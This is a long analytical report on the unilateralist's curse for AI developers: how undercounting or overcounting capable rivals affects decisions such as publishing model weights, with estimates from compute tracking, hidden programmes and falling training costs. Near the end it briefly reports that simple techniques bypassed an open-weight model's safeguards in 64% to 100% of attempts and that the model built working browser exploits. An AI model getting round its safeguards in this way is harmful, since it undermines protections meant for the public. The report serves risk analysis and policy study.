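If a bad step does twice as much harm as a good step does good, and all ten developers believe there are only three of them, they do worse than if nobody acted. They take 58% of bad steps, and the harm outweighs the gain from taking 95% of good ones. A large group breaks even with inaction when it undercounts by a factor of about 2.4 (calculated here). Overcounting can waste opportunities, but in this model it never leaves the group worse off than inaction.

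For some irreversible steps, it is plausible to assume that the harm is three times as large as the benefit. A developer that wrongly publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, whereas one that wrongly withholds them can publish them later and lose only the benefit of the intervening months.

The limit of three comes from the accuracy of the signal. With evidence that is right nine times in ten, the number of developers matters until a step's potential harm reaches nine times its benefit, and with evidence that is right 99 times in 100, the limit rises to 99 times. A developer can make the number relevant again by running more tests. Two independent favorable signals of the original accuracy give odds of 9 to 1, which would justify a lone developer in taking a step whose potential harm is five times its benefit. If an actor can wait for arbitrarily strong evidence, as in the model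 with normally distributed errors, there is always some threshold at which it should act, and that threshold always depends on N.

At the other extreme, missing a good step may be so bad that everyone should act on every favorable signal. This holds only if missing a good step is at least 27 times as bad as taking a bad one when there are five actors, and 6,561 times as bad when there are ten (worked here). A developer that believes a step has enormous benefits therefore still needs to know how many others could take it.

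### Whether acting alone has mostly done good

Overcounting makes developers miss good steps, so the harm it does depends on how often unilateral steps turn out to be good. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argued that they usually do. His examples were Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear missile warning to be false; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. A general rule of deference would add to the many forces that already discourage people from acting alone, which he said include the urge to conform, loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and, above all, the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything.

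Most of these examples do not fit the conditions for the curse. The people who opposed Schindler and Tubman did not share their aims, so their opposition was not an honest estimate of the common good. Other hospitals could test hand-washing and abandon it if it failed. Petrov prevented harm by declining to raise an alarm, which is the kind of restraint the correction recommends.

A commenter on Hornbein's post made a similar point about Daniel Ellsberg. Many of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers exposed. If they would have kept quiet whatever they thought of a leak, their acting rate was close to zero and their silence was no evidence against leaking. Under the odds formula, Ellsberg should then have trusted his own judgement. On this reading, the correction still holds, but not every silent colleague should be counted as an independent judge.

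Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that a majority might have favoured publishing the papers Ellsberg leaked, if the relevant group includes outsiders as well as those able to leak them. Their example of a lone actor causing harm was Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little damage. Many others could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

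The main reply from Bostrom and colleagues is that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference. A developer then has to judge whether its own field is now too bold or too timid. If the field is already too timid, overcounting capable developers makes the problem worse.

The two-signal model shows how much could depend on that judgement. Suppose that ten developers consider steps of which three in four are good, and that both mistakes are equally bad. The best acting rate rises from 0.22 to 0.39. If the developers all believe there are 5 of them, they keep 95% of the achievable benefit. If they all believe there are 20, they keep 90%, so overcounting now does more harm than undercounting. Developers that ignored the curse would keep 91% (calculated for this report). If Hornbein is right about how often lone initiatives succeed, a group that corrects for twice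 the true number can therefore do slightly worse than one that makes no correction.

Hornbein accepted that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, but he thought that people there already understood the dangers and that altruists acting alone were at most a minor factor. *The Progressive*'s publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism does not fit this view well, since its staff knew that they were helping other countries to build the bomb and believed that the public benefit was greater. Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether the past is a good guide. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas a new technology might now end human history or bring lasting safety. Another replied that people in any age could say the same about their own inventions.

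*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) offers a more useful test, which is whether anything will catch one actor's mistake. A researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials are designed to find such problems. An entrepreneur can back an idea that most people think is worthless, because society gains from the few that succeed. In such fields a bad first step does little harm, and a researcher who held back because many others were screening the same molecules would be overcorrecting.

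Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three groups. Within AI, he expected large companies to need more caution than small ones. Governments can often regulate a small company's product after its release, but a large company can reach so many people at once that a harmful product becomes too popular to withdraw. By that reasoning, undercounting is a more serious mistake for a large company than for a small one. The reasoning applies less well to model weights, because a small laboratory's release is as hard to recall as a large one's.

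## Secret state programmes and undisclosed projects

A count of capable AI developers based on public sources can miss secret state programmes and private companies that have not announced themselves. It can also be wrong about what a known laboratory can do, because the laboratory's best model is unreleased. As of December 2026, there is good public evidence of unreleased models but much weaker evidence of hidden companies and state programmes.

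### Unreleased models at known laboratories

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney used this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier* to show that leading companies increasingly have unreleased systems well ahead of anything the public can use.

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The institute, a think tank, wants companies to disclose such models, so it has an interest in the gap looking serious, but much of its explanation is mundane. Staff need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. The institute thinks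 the gap is probably widening, because companies now give selected security specialists access before the public.

An unreleased model adds no name to the list of developers, but it can change N for a particular step. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model and wonders whether to publish the details. It thinks each of its four rivals has an even chance of having found the same thing. The rivals are naive, and none has published. In the two-signal model, a rival holds back either because it lacks the capability or because it has seen red:

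if publication is bad: ½ + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875

if publication is good: ½ + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625

If it is uncertain whether the other four developers are capable, the fact that none of them publishes favours "bad" by (0.875/0.625)^4, or 3.8 to 1. If all four were certainly capable, the ratio would be 81 to 1. A developer whose own assessment favours publication should put the chance that publication is good at 44% in the uncertain case and 4% in the certain one (calculated for this report).

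That calculation treats the rivals' discoveries as independent. Suppose instead that, because of shared research, either all four rivals have the capability or none does, with equal odds. Their restraint then favours "bad" by only 1.3 to 1, and the chance that publication is good rises to 70% (this report's calculation). The developer should therefore publish, even though it still gives each rival a 50% chance of being capable.

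### Private projects that do not announce themselves

In August 2026 a powerful model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 August that the model was free and that its unnamed provider kept every prompt. Three days later, *Ox Alpha* (Euronews, 2026) still described it as a model no one would admit to making.

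The maker of Ox Alpha turned out to be Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which was already well known. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that the company had claimed the model and published its weights. Anyone who had added the unknown developer to a list that included Z.ai would have counted the company twice. An anonymous model should raise the expected number of developers only by the probability that its maker is not already on the list.

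The episode also showed that a company can offer a strong model to the public for days without outsiders learning who runs it. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reports Z.ai's statement that Chinese-made chips handled every request during the test. A developer that estimated its Chinese rivals' resources from imports of American chips would have missed that capacity.

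Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is a different case because it is publicly known but does not disclose its progress. The America First Policy Institute wrote that the US government has no view into the company because it has never released a model. That is an inference, since a company can brief officials privately. Either way, other developers can list the company but have no product from which to judge whether it could take a given step.

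It is speculation that any private company has secretly trained a frontier model. Companies usually need investors, staff and customers, and have to tell them something about what they do. A small team that needs only a copy of somebody else's model can stay secret more easily.

### State programmes

The US military openly uses frontier models. In May 2026 it reached agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* (2026). Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that officials had detailed early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models".

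The Pentagon has also planned to let companies such as OpenAI train models on classified data. Until then, models could read such data but not learn from it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a company's model would be copied into an accredited data centre and trained there. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. It is unclear whether this training has begun, or whether the military-tuned models that Vincent described have learned from classified material.

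These arrangements could let the Pentagon take steps that need only a copy of a model, such as using it for a purpose its maker opposes, if officials control the copy. They do not enable the Pentagon to train a frontier model alone. Other developers would find it hard to judge what the Pentagon could do, because the abilities of a model trained on secret data would probably be secret too.

The existence of a covert American programme to build frontier models from scratch is speculation. The public agreements neither reveal one nor rule one out, although a government that can use several companies' best models has less reason to duplicate them.

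The most relevant public evidence on China is about what officials want. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were pursuing everything from chips to applications, but that their goal was not artificial general intelligence. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) likewise reported that officials were focusing on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

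Both accounts are evidence against a vast secret race to general intelligence. They are weaker evidence against a smaller programme with a narrow purpose, since an intelligence service does not need general intelligence to break encryption or find software flaws. Outsiders also cannot easily check what China does with its chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know this without better information, such as from identity checks on customers who rent computing power. A developer therefore has to weigh the possibility of a secret Chinese state programme at the frontier with little direct evidence either way.

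### How much computing power is unaccounted for

Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, so one way to look for hidden actors is to find out where the world's chips are and who uses them. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the list of AI companies discussed earlier, measures AI computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

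Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the 13 large American sites in its database at about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. Epoch AI had therefore found roughly 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by November 2025, and about 85% was outside its tracking. A widely read TechSpot report reversed these shares, saying that the data centres too obscure for Epoch AI to find held roughly 15%.

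The database's coverage has since grown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44%, across 86 sites, in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46% by 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites outside the database could therefore hold between 21% and 70% of the total. Part of the increase may come from a change of base, because the newer percentages refer to chips in operation and the 2025 one to chips delivered.

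Coverage of China is particularly poor. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, includes 86 sites, of which only three are Chinese. It attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI has examined one large Chinese site in detail, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China would need about 14 sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2 (calculated here), but nobody can tell from one site how many others it has.

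An unmapped data centre may still have a known owner. Epoch AI estimated from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if those five companies owned every site that Epoch AI now tracks, they would still own about a quarter of the world's capacity at sites it does not track. That last share is this report's own calculation, from figures a year apart.

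Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal who uses them, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for individual data centres are often secret.

### Why spare chips set only a loose limit

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that five leading American laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. It put that capacity at about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. The central estimates in Epoch AI's more detailed *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to 6.1 million for the five laboratories, or 38% of the total, which leaves 9.9 million for everyone else (calculated for this report).

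The last column of the table shows how many more fleets of each size those remaining chips could supply (worked here).

| Laboratory | Computing power used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Fleets of this size in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 9 |
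| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 16 |

If a laboratory needs at least as much computing power as SpaceXAI, there is room for 16 others. Treating this as an estimate of how many exist would be a serious mistake. In the two-signal model, developers who believed there were 21 actors (the five laboratories and 16 more) would act on 10% of green lights. If only the five existed, they would miss 67% of good steps, compared with 14% if they had the right count (calculated for this report).

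Most of the remaining chips probably have ordinary uses. Epoch AI suggests that they may serve smaller language-model companies, people running models with published weights, and work on image and video generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendations. Epoch AI (2026) has so far estimated chip use only for American developers, so the remainder also includes the chips that well-known Chinese laboratories use. It also includes any chips that Microsoft and Amazon devote to their own frontier models, an amount that Epoch AI could not estimate but thought might be large.

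The limit is lower if a hidden project has to own its chips. Owners outside the top five hold 29% of the total, or about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. If SpaceXAI owns the chips it uses, the rest could supply only six more fleets the size of SpaceXAI's (this report's calculation), and Chinese companies and specialist cloud firms already own some of those chips.

The limit can also be too low. OpenAI spent roughly half of its computing power in 2025 on serving users. A project with no customers could do the same research with half the chips, which would double the limit in the last row from 16 to 32. Epoch AI's ownership records also miss some chips, and developers need fewer chips as training becomes more efficient.

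For steps that require only a copy of a model, such as publishing its weights, counting chips sets no useful limit.

### What reveals a large project

Large projects leave physical evidence because chips turn electricity into heat. Most modern AI data centres have cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often state how much power the generators supply. Epoch AI's researchers estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate how many chips it contains.

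These estimates are fairly accurate once someone has found the site. When Epoch AI could compare its cooling model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. For one building at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts.

Companies' own announcements are less dependable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. It recommends satellite images as one of several ways to verify future international agreements on AI. It also discusses objections from the researchers Heim and Pilz, who had argued that such images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside. The federation accepts that satellites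 cannot show indoor hardware, but considers them good enough to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity.

Construction also gives advance warning of large projects. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of capacity. A developer that plans only a short delay can therefore ignore any project of that size that is not yet under construction, but not newcomers that rent capacity in existing buildings.

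Satellite images cannot show what a data centre is for, because the same chips can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions or choose advertisements. Chip sales and hiring provide other evidence. A handful of companies supply most AI chips and know their direct customers. Experienced researchers are few enough that the press reports when a prominent one changes employer, so a project that hired many of them would be noticeable.

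A single employee can also reveal a project deliberately. If each of 500 employees independently had a 0.1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 39% in the first year and 78% over three years (calculated here). Real employees do not act independently, and a state can choose loyal people and threaten severe penalties. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people, yet the public did not learn of it until August 1945. Soviet spies had known about it for years.

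A developer that has found no trace of a hidden project should lower its estimate of the chance that one exists, but perhaps not by much. Suppose its estimate starts at 20%, and a hidden project would be equally likely to use any part of the world's computing power. Tracking covers 46% of that power. If outsiders can identify the users of half of what is tracked, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 16%.

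Several kinds of evidence together would be much more informative than one. Suppose power use, chip purchases and staff movements each had an even chance of revealing a secret programme. If none of them showed anything, the probability that one exists would fall from 20% to 3% (both figures are this report's own calculations). This assumes that the three fail independently. A government serious about secrecy would hide all three, so the real figure should be higher than 3%.

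### What disclosure and inspection add

Governments can ask developers directly. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a voluntary programme for US agencies to test a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. The America First Policy Institute pointed out that this testing applies to models intended for release. Officials and companies may also discuss models still under development, but the institute found it unclear whether the government could test them.

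Export controls had a similar gap. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name, but according to a reportedly leaked copy of the order, the restriction did not cover their successors. The institute proposed that the government include unreleased models in the testing programme, require access to them, or have companies report on them regularly.

Even a complete official record might not help other developers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the National Security Agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part in government testing. The government may therefore have a better count of capable developers than any laboratory, while a laboratory cannot tell which of its rivals officials have tested or what the officials learned.

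Independent evaluators who work inside a company can see models that the public cannot. If the company lets them publish their findings, they can confirm a suspected capability. In the example of four rivals that each have an even chance of being capable, confirming that two are capable would strengthen the evidence against publication from their restraint from 3.8:1 to 18:1. The developer's estimate of the probability that publication is good would then fall from 44% to 15% (calculated for this report).

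Evaluators can work only with developers that invite them, and disclosure rules reach only companies that officials know about. Both reduce uncertainty about what declared developers can do, but not about secret state programmes or unannounced companies.

### How well the United States counted nuclear programmes

US intelligence agencies have spent decades trying to identify other countries' nuclear weapons programmes and have made large mistakes in both directions. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, also surprised American officials.

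After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much larger than US intelligence agencies had realised. In 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but after the invasion of 2003 investigators found that it was not. The earlier error contributed to the later one, because analysts who had missed a real programme were reluctant to be reassured by a lack of evidence. An AI developer that has been surprised by one hidden rival could similarly overestimate how many others there are.

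Predictions of how many countries would have nuclear weapons have tended to be too high. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. By the end of that decade the number was between six and eight, depending on whether we count India, which had tested a single device, and South Africa, which was only just completing its first. If seven actors in the two-signal model all planned for twenty, they would miss 55% of good steps, compared with 16% if they had counted correctly (calculated for this report). Some of the gap between Kennedy's figure and the outcome may reflect successful prevention, since his figure was a warning and governments responded to such fears with a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

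Famous cases like these do not show how often analysts are wrong. Failures attract more attention than correct estimates, which makes analysts look worse than they were. But the record may also omit programmes that countries abandoned before anyone discovered them, and leaving out those misses makes analysts look better.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A nuclear programme needs weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, which have few civilian uses, while AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. A nuclear test can reveal a programme that analysts have missed, as the Soviet test did when American aircraft collected its radioactive dust, but a laboratory can test an AI model without any outward sign.

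Nuclear analysts could focus on a short list of governments with the necessary industry and a motive, and they usually had years to correct a mistake. An AI developer has to consider companies as well as states, and a new model can change the number of capable developers within months. Stolen weights widen the difference, because no country could obtain a working nuclear arsenal by copying a file.

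## Falling training costs and a count that keeps changing

Even if a developer found every hidden project today, its count would be wrong a year from now. The cost of building an AI model of any given capability is falling, so organisations that cannot afford one this year may be able to next year. Most organisations still cannot take the lead, because the most capable model in the world is becoming more expensive to build.

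If a step needs the best model in existence, N depends on the rising cost of training such a model. Otherwise, it depends on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that can write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. The ability required is fixed, so more organisations become capable of publishing such a model each year.

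### How fast the two costs are moving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Families of Meta's LLaMA models, whose members share a training recipe, showed how much capability rises with computing power alone: 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of computing power goes up by one. At constant computing power, frontier models still gained 0.297 points a year, which Ho and colleagues put down to better algorithms. A developer without those algorithms would have needed

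e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

times as much computing power to make the same gain.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. Two of the three LLaMA families gave fourfold and fivefold improvements. The third gave twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. They did exclude models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, so a follower that copies in this way could save more than the estimate suggests.

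Spending at the frontier, by contrast, is rising. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of this money pays for serving customers rather than training.

Investment in the largest training run has about tripled each year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If that continues and efficiency improves sixfold in the next year, matching this year's best model next year will cost about an eighteenth as much as building next year's best (calculated for this report, ignoring changes in chip prices).

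### How long followers take

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a more direct measure of how quickly a capability spreads. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. For general capability, Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in the first part of 2026. These figures come from different tests and dates, so they do not show whether the gap is now widening or closing.

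The gap starts when a closed model appears in public. If its developer had the capability two months earlier, as the America First Policy Institute's estimate for early 2026 suggests, the developer has eight or nine months between reaching a cyber capability and seeing that capability in a downloadable model. That is ample time for a decision that takes a few weeks, but too short for a plan to hold back for a year.

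An average gap can also hide sudden changes. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap moves in cycles: one laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and copy it. On this account, N for a new capability starts at one or two and then rises suddenly. There are also many followers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most-used models on OpenRouter came from five Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. All five models had downloadable weights, and a sixth Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had just released a prominent model.

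Reliable figures for these models' training costs are scarce. The best-known cheap model is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that its training took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 rivalled. Suppose a rented H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. R1's training would then have cost $5.6 million, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost $139 million (both figures calculated here).

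Those sums cover only the training itself. Epoch AI cautioned that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated, and noted that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. An organisation that can pay for one run may be unable to pay for the experiments that precede it, so a count of capable developers based on the price of the final run will be too high.

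### Converting a fall in cost into a number of actors

To turn a cost into a count, a developer needs to know how many organisations can afford each amount. A simple assumption is that the number able to spend at least c falls as a power of c:

N(c) = A × c^(−α),

where A is a constant and α measures how quickly the number thins out as the price rises. If the cost falls by a factor of k, the new number is

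N(c/k) = A × (c/k)^(−α) = k^α × N(c).

A k-fold fall in cost therefore multiplies N by k^α. The table applies this to a sixfold fall over one year. In the two-signal model, the two middle columns show what happens in a large group if everyone keeps using last year's count. With the right count, the group would take 42% of bad steps and miss 19% of good ones. All figures were calculated for this report.

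| α | N is multiplied by | Bad steps taken | Good steps missed | Time for N to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 58% | 8% | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 74% | 2% | 9 months |
| 1 | 6 | 96% | Under 0.1% | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 15 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 3 months |

By the same arithmetic, the count N grows by 8% during a one-month delay and almost fifteenfold during a three-year delay if α = 0.5.

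Nobody knows α. Epoch AI found that computing power is very unevenly spread over AI models, with a few at the frontier and many far below it. The formula assumes roughly this pattern, but for organisations rather than models. Epoch AI's figures for the five leading American laboratories show how little can be learned about α from the top of the range. All five used at least 0.62 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and only OpenAI used as much as 1.74 million, which implies an α of 1.6. Without the smallest of the five, the same calculation gives 2.5 (calculated for this report). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes many of the underlying estimates as substantially uncertain, and a value fitted to the five richest laboratories may be quite wrong for the organisations below them.

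Uncertainty about α does less damage than ignoring the growth in the number of actors. Suppose there were ten actors last year, and α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, so that there are now 24 or 60. The best acting rate is 0.053, almost the same as the 0.052 that would be best if the number were known to be 42, the average of the two. Last year's rate was 0.22. If developers kept to it, a group of 24 would take 74% of bad steps and a group of 60 would take 96% (calculated here).

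N may not grow smoothly, however. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If many organisations had a tenth of the leaders' resources and none had an amount in between, a sixfold annual fall in training costs would add no capable developers in the first year. After about 15 months, all of these organisations would become capable at nearly the same time (this report's calculation). A developer that saw N stay flat for the first year would have no warning of the jump.

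The observed gap of four to seven months is much shorter than 15 months, and copying probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI thought that training on a stronger model's outputs, loosely called distillation, could reduce severalfold the computing power a follower needs. If distillation cuts that requirement to a third, the remaining gap closes in eight months (calculated for this report).

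Newcomers that copy the leaders may also think like them. In the earlier example with errors correlated at 0.5, going from ten actors to twenty raised the effective number only from 4.5 to 6.1. The table above treats every newcomer as independent, so it overstates the risk if newcomers share the leaders' mistakes.

### Counting developers by computing power

Regulators often identify the most capable models by the number of operations used to train them, and 10^26 is a common threshold. A simple way to count capable developers would be to count those that have trained a model above this threshold or could afford to.

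In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

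A count of only the developers with models above 10^26 operations could thus have left out the makers of some of the world's best models. Counting the organisations that can afford 10^26 operations has the same weakness. If 10^25 is enough for the capability in question, the true number is 3.2 times that count at α = 0.5 and ten times at α = 1 (this report's calculation).

A run of 10^26 operations needs only a small share of the world's chips. Spread over a hundred days, it would occupy about 29,000 H100s at the efficiency assumed above, or less than 5% of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 (calculated here). The earlier limit on the number of hidden projects assumed that each needs a fleet as large as SpaceXAI's, so it is too low for developers who already know how to train such a model and want to train only one.

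The difficulty is knowing how to train a model efficiently. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it cannot see their figures. If so, another organisation would need more computing power to build the same model until it learned Anthropic's methods. The disclosure therefore immediately adds to N, the number of capable developers, only those organisations that already have comparable methods. It also increases the number that could become capable if Anthropic's methods leaked.

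Forum users who discussed the disclosure disagreed about how much it changes. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters too small to monitor. Another user thought it made covert projects easier than one such proposal had assumed. Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26, and guessed that matching them would still take at least that much. He also halved his earlier estimate of the computing power used to train some earlier Claude models, which had been about 50,000 H100s' worth, showing how far off an informed outsider can be.

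A model's performance after its first stage of training may also be a poor guide to what it can eventually do. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan compared three OpenAI models that were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage. Their scores on a general index of capability were 127, 142.5 and 149. Large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error, had produced big gains with almost no change in text prediction. An organisation that skipped a large first stage and started from somebody else's published weights could therefore become capable without appearing in a count of big training runs.

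In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about ten notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast is hard to score because developers usually keep training figures secret, and a tally based on outside estimates would repeat the errors in those estimates. Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that the number is running below what outsiders would have expected, since it shows that a leading company crossed that threshold less often than they thought. But one company's disclosure can't settle the question for the whole industry.

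The forecast is still useful because it shows how much the count depends on whether the computing threshold is fixed or moves with the largest training run. The projected number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations grows more than twentyfold between 2026 and 2030. The number released each year with at least a tenth of the largest run's computing power grows by only 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. A developer worried about a capability that needs 10^26 operations should therefore expect the number of rivals to rise rapidly, while one worried about a step that only near-frontier models allow should expect it to rise slowly.

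Neither figure is a count of actors. One company can train several of the models, so developers that mistook the forecast of 30 models for 30 actors could overcount badly. They could make the same error by treating spare chips as hidden laboratories. But Epoch AI excluded undisclosed models and counted a model with published weights only once, however many people could use it.

### What keeps the number down

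Estimating the number of capable developers from training costs assumes that money is the only obstacle. Access to chips is another, because chips are concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where American export controls limit purchases. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and domestic production may catch up eventually. The world's new capacity is also growing by a factor of about two and a half each year, so this obstacle may weaken even if each country's share stays the same.

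Skilled researchers are also scarce, and the leading laboratories can outbid others for them. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Followers need data too, including tasks for reinforcement learning. Copying a stronger model's answers supplies some of this data, but Epoch AI doubted that it could entirely replace reinforcement learning.

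Access controls make copying harder, because a rival must get past them to collect a model's answers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, only to selected organisations. But access controls only delay increases in N. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry, in an independent comparison, also placed GLM-5.3 close behind the closed models.

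Training a model takes chips, researchers and data as well as money, so N, the number of capable developers, can be far smaller than the number of organisations that can afford the training. These requirements matter little once the weights are public and the step requires only a copy of them.

### How a developer raises the count itself

A developer has to estimate N from outside, but its own decisions also cause some of N's growth. Publishing weights has the largest effect, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows. The model later built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A hobbyist could now afford a task that had recently required a restricted model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the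 model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so the safeguards did little to limit N.

The increase is also permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the risk of misuse from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible".

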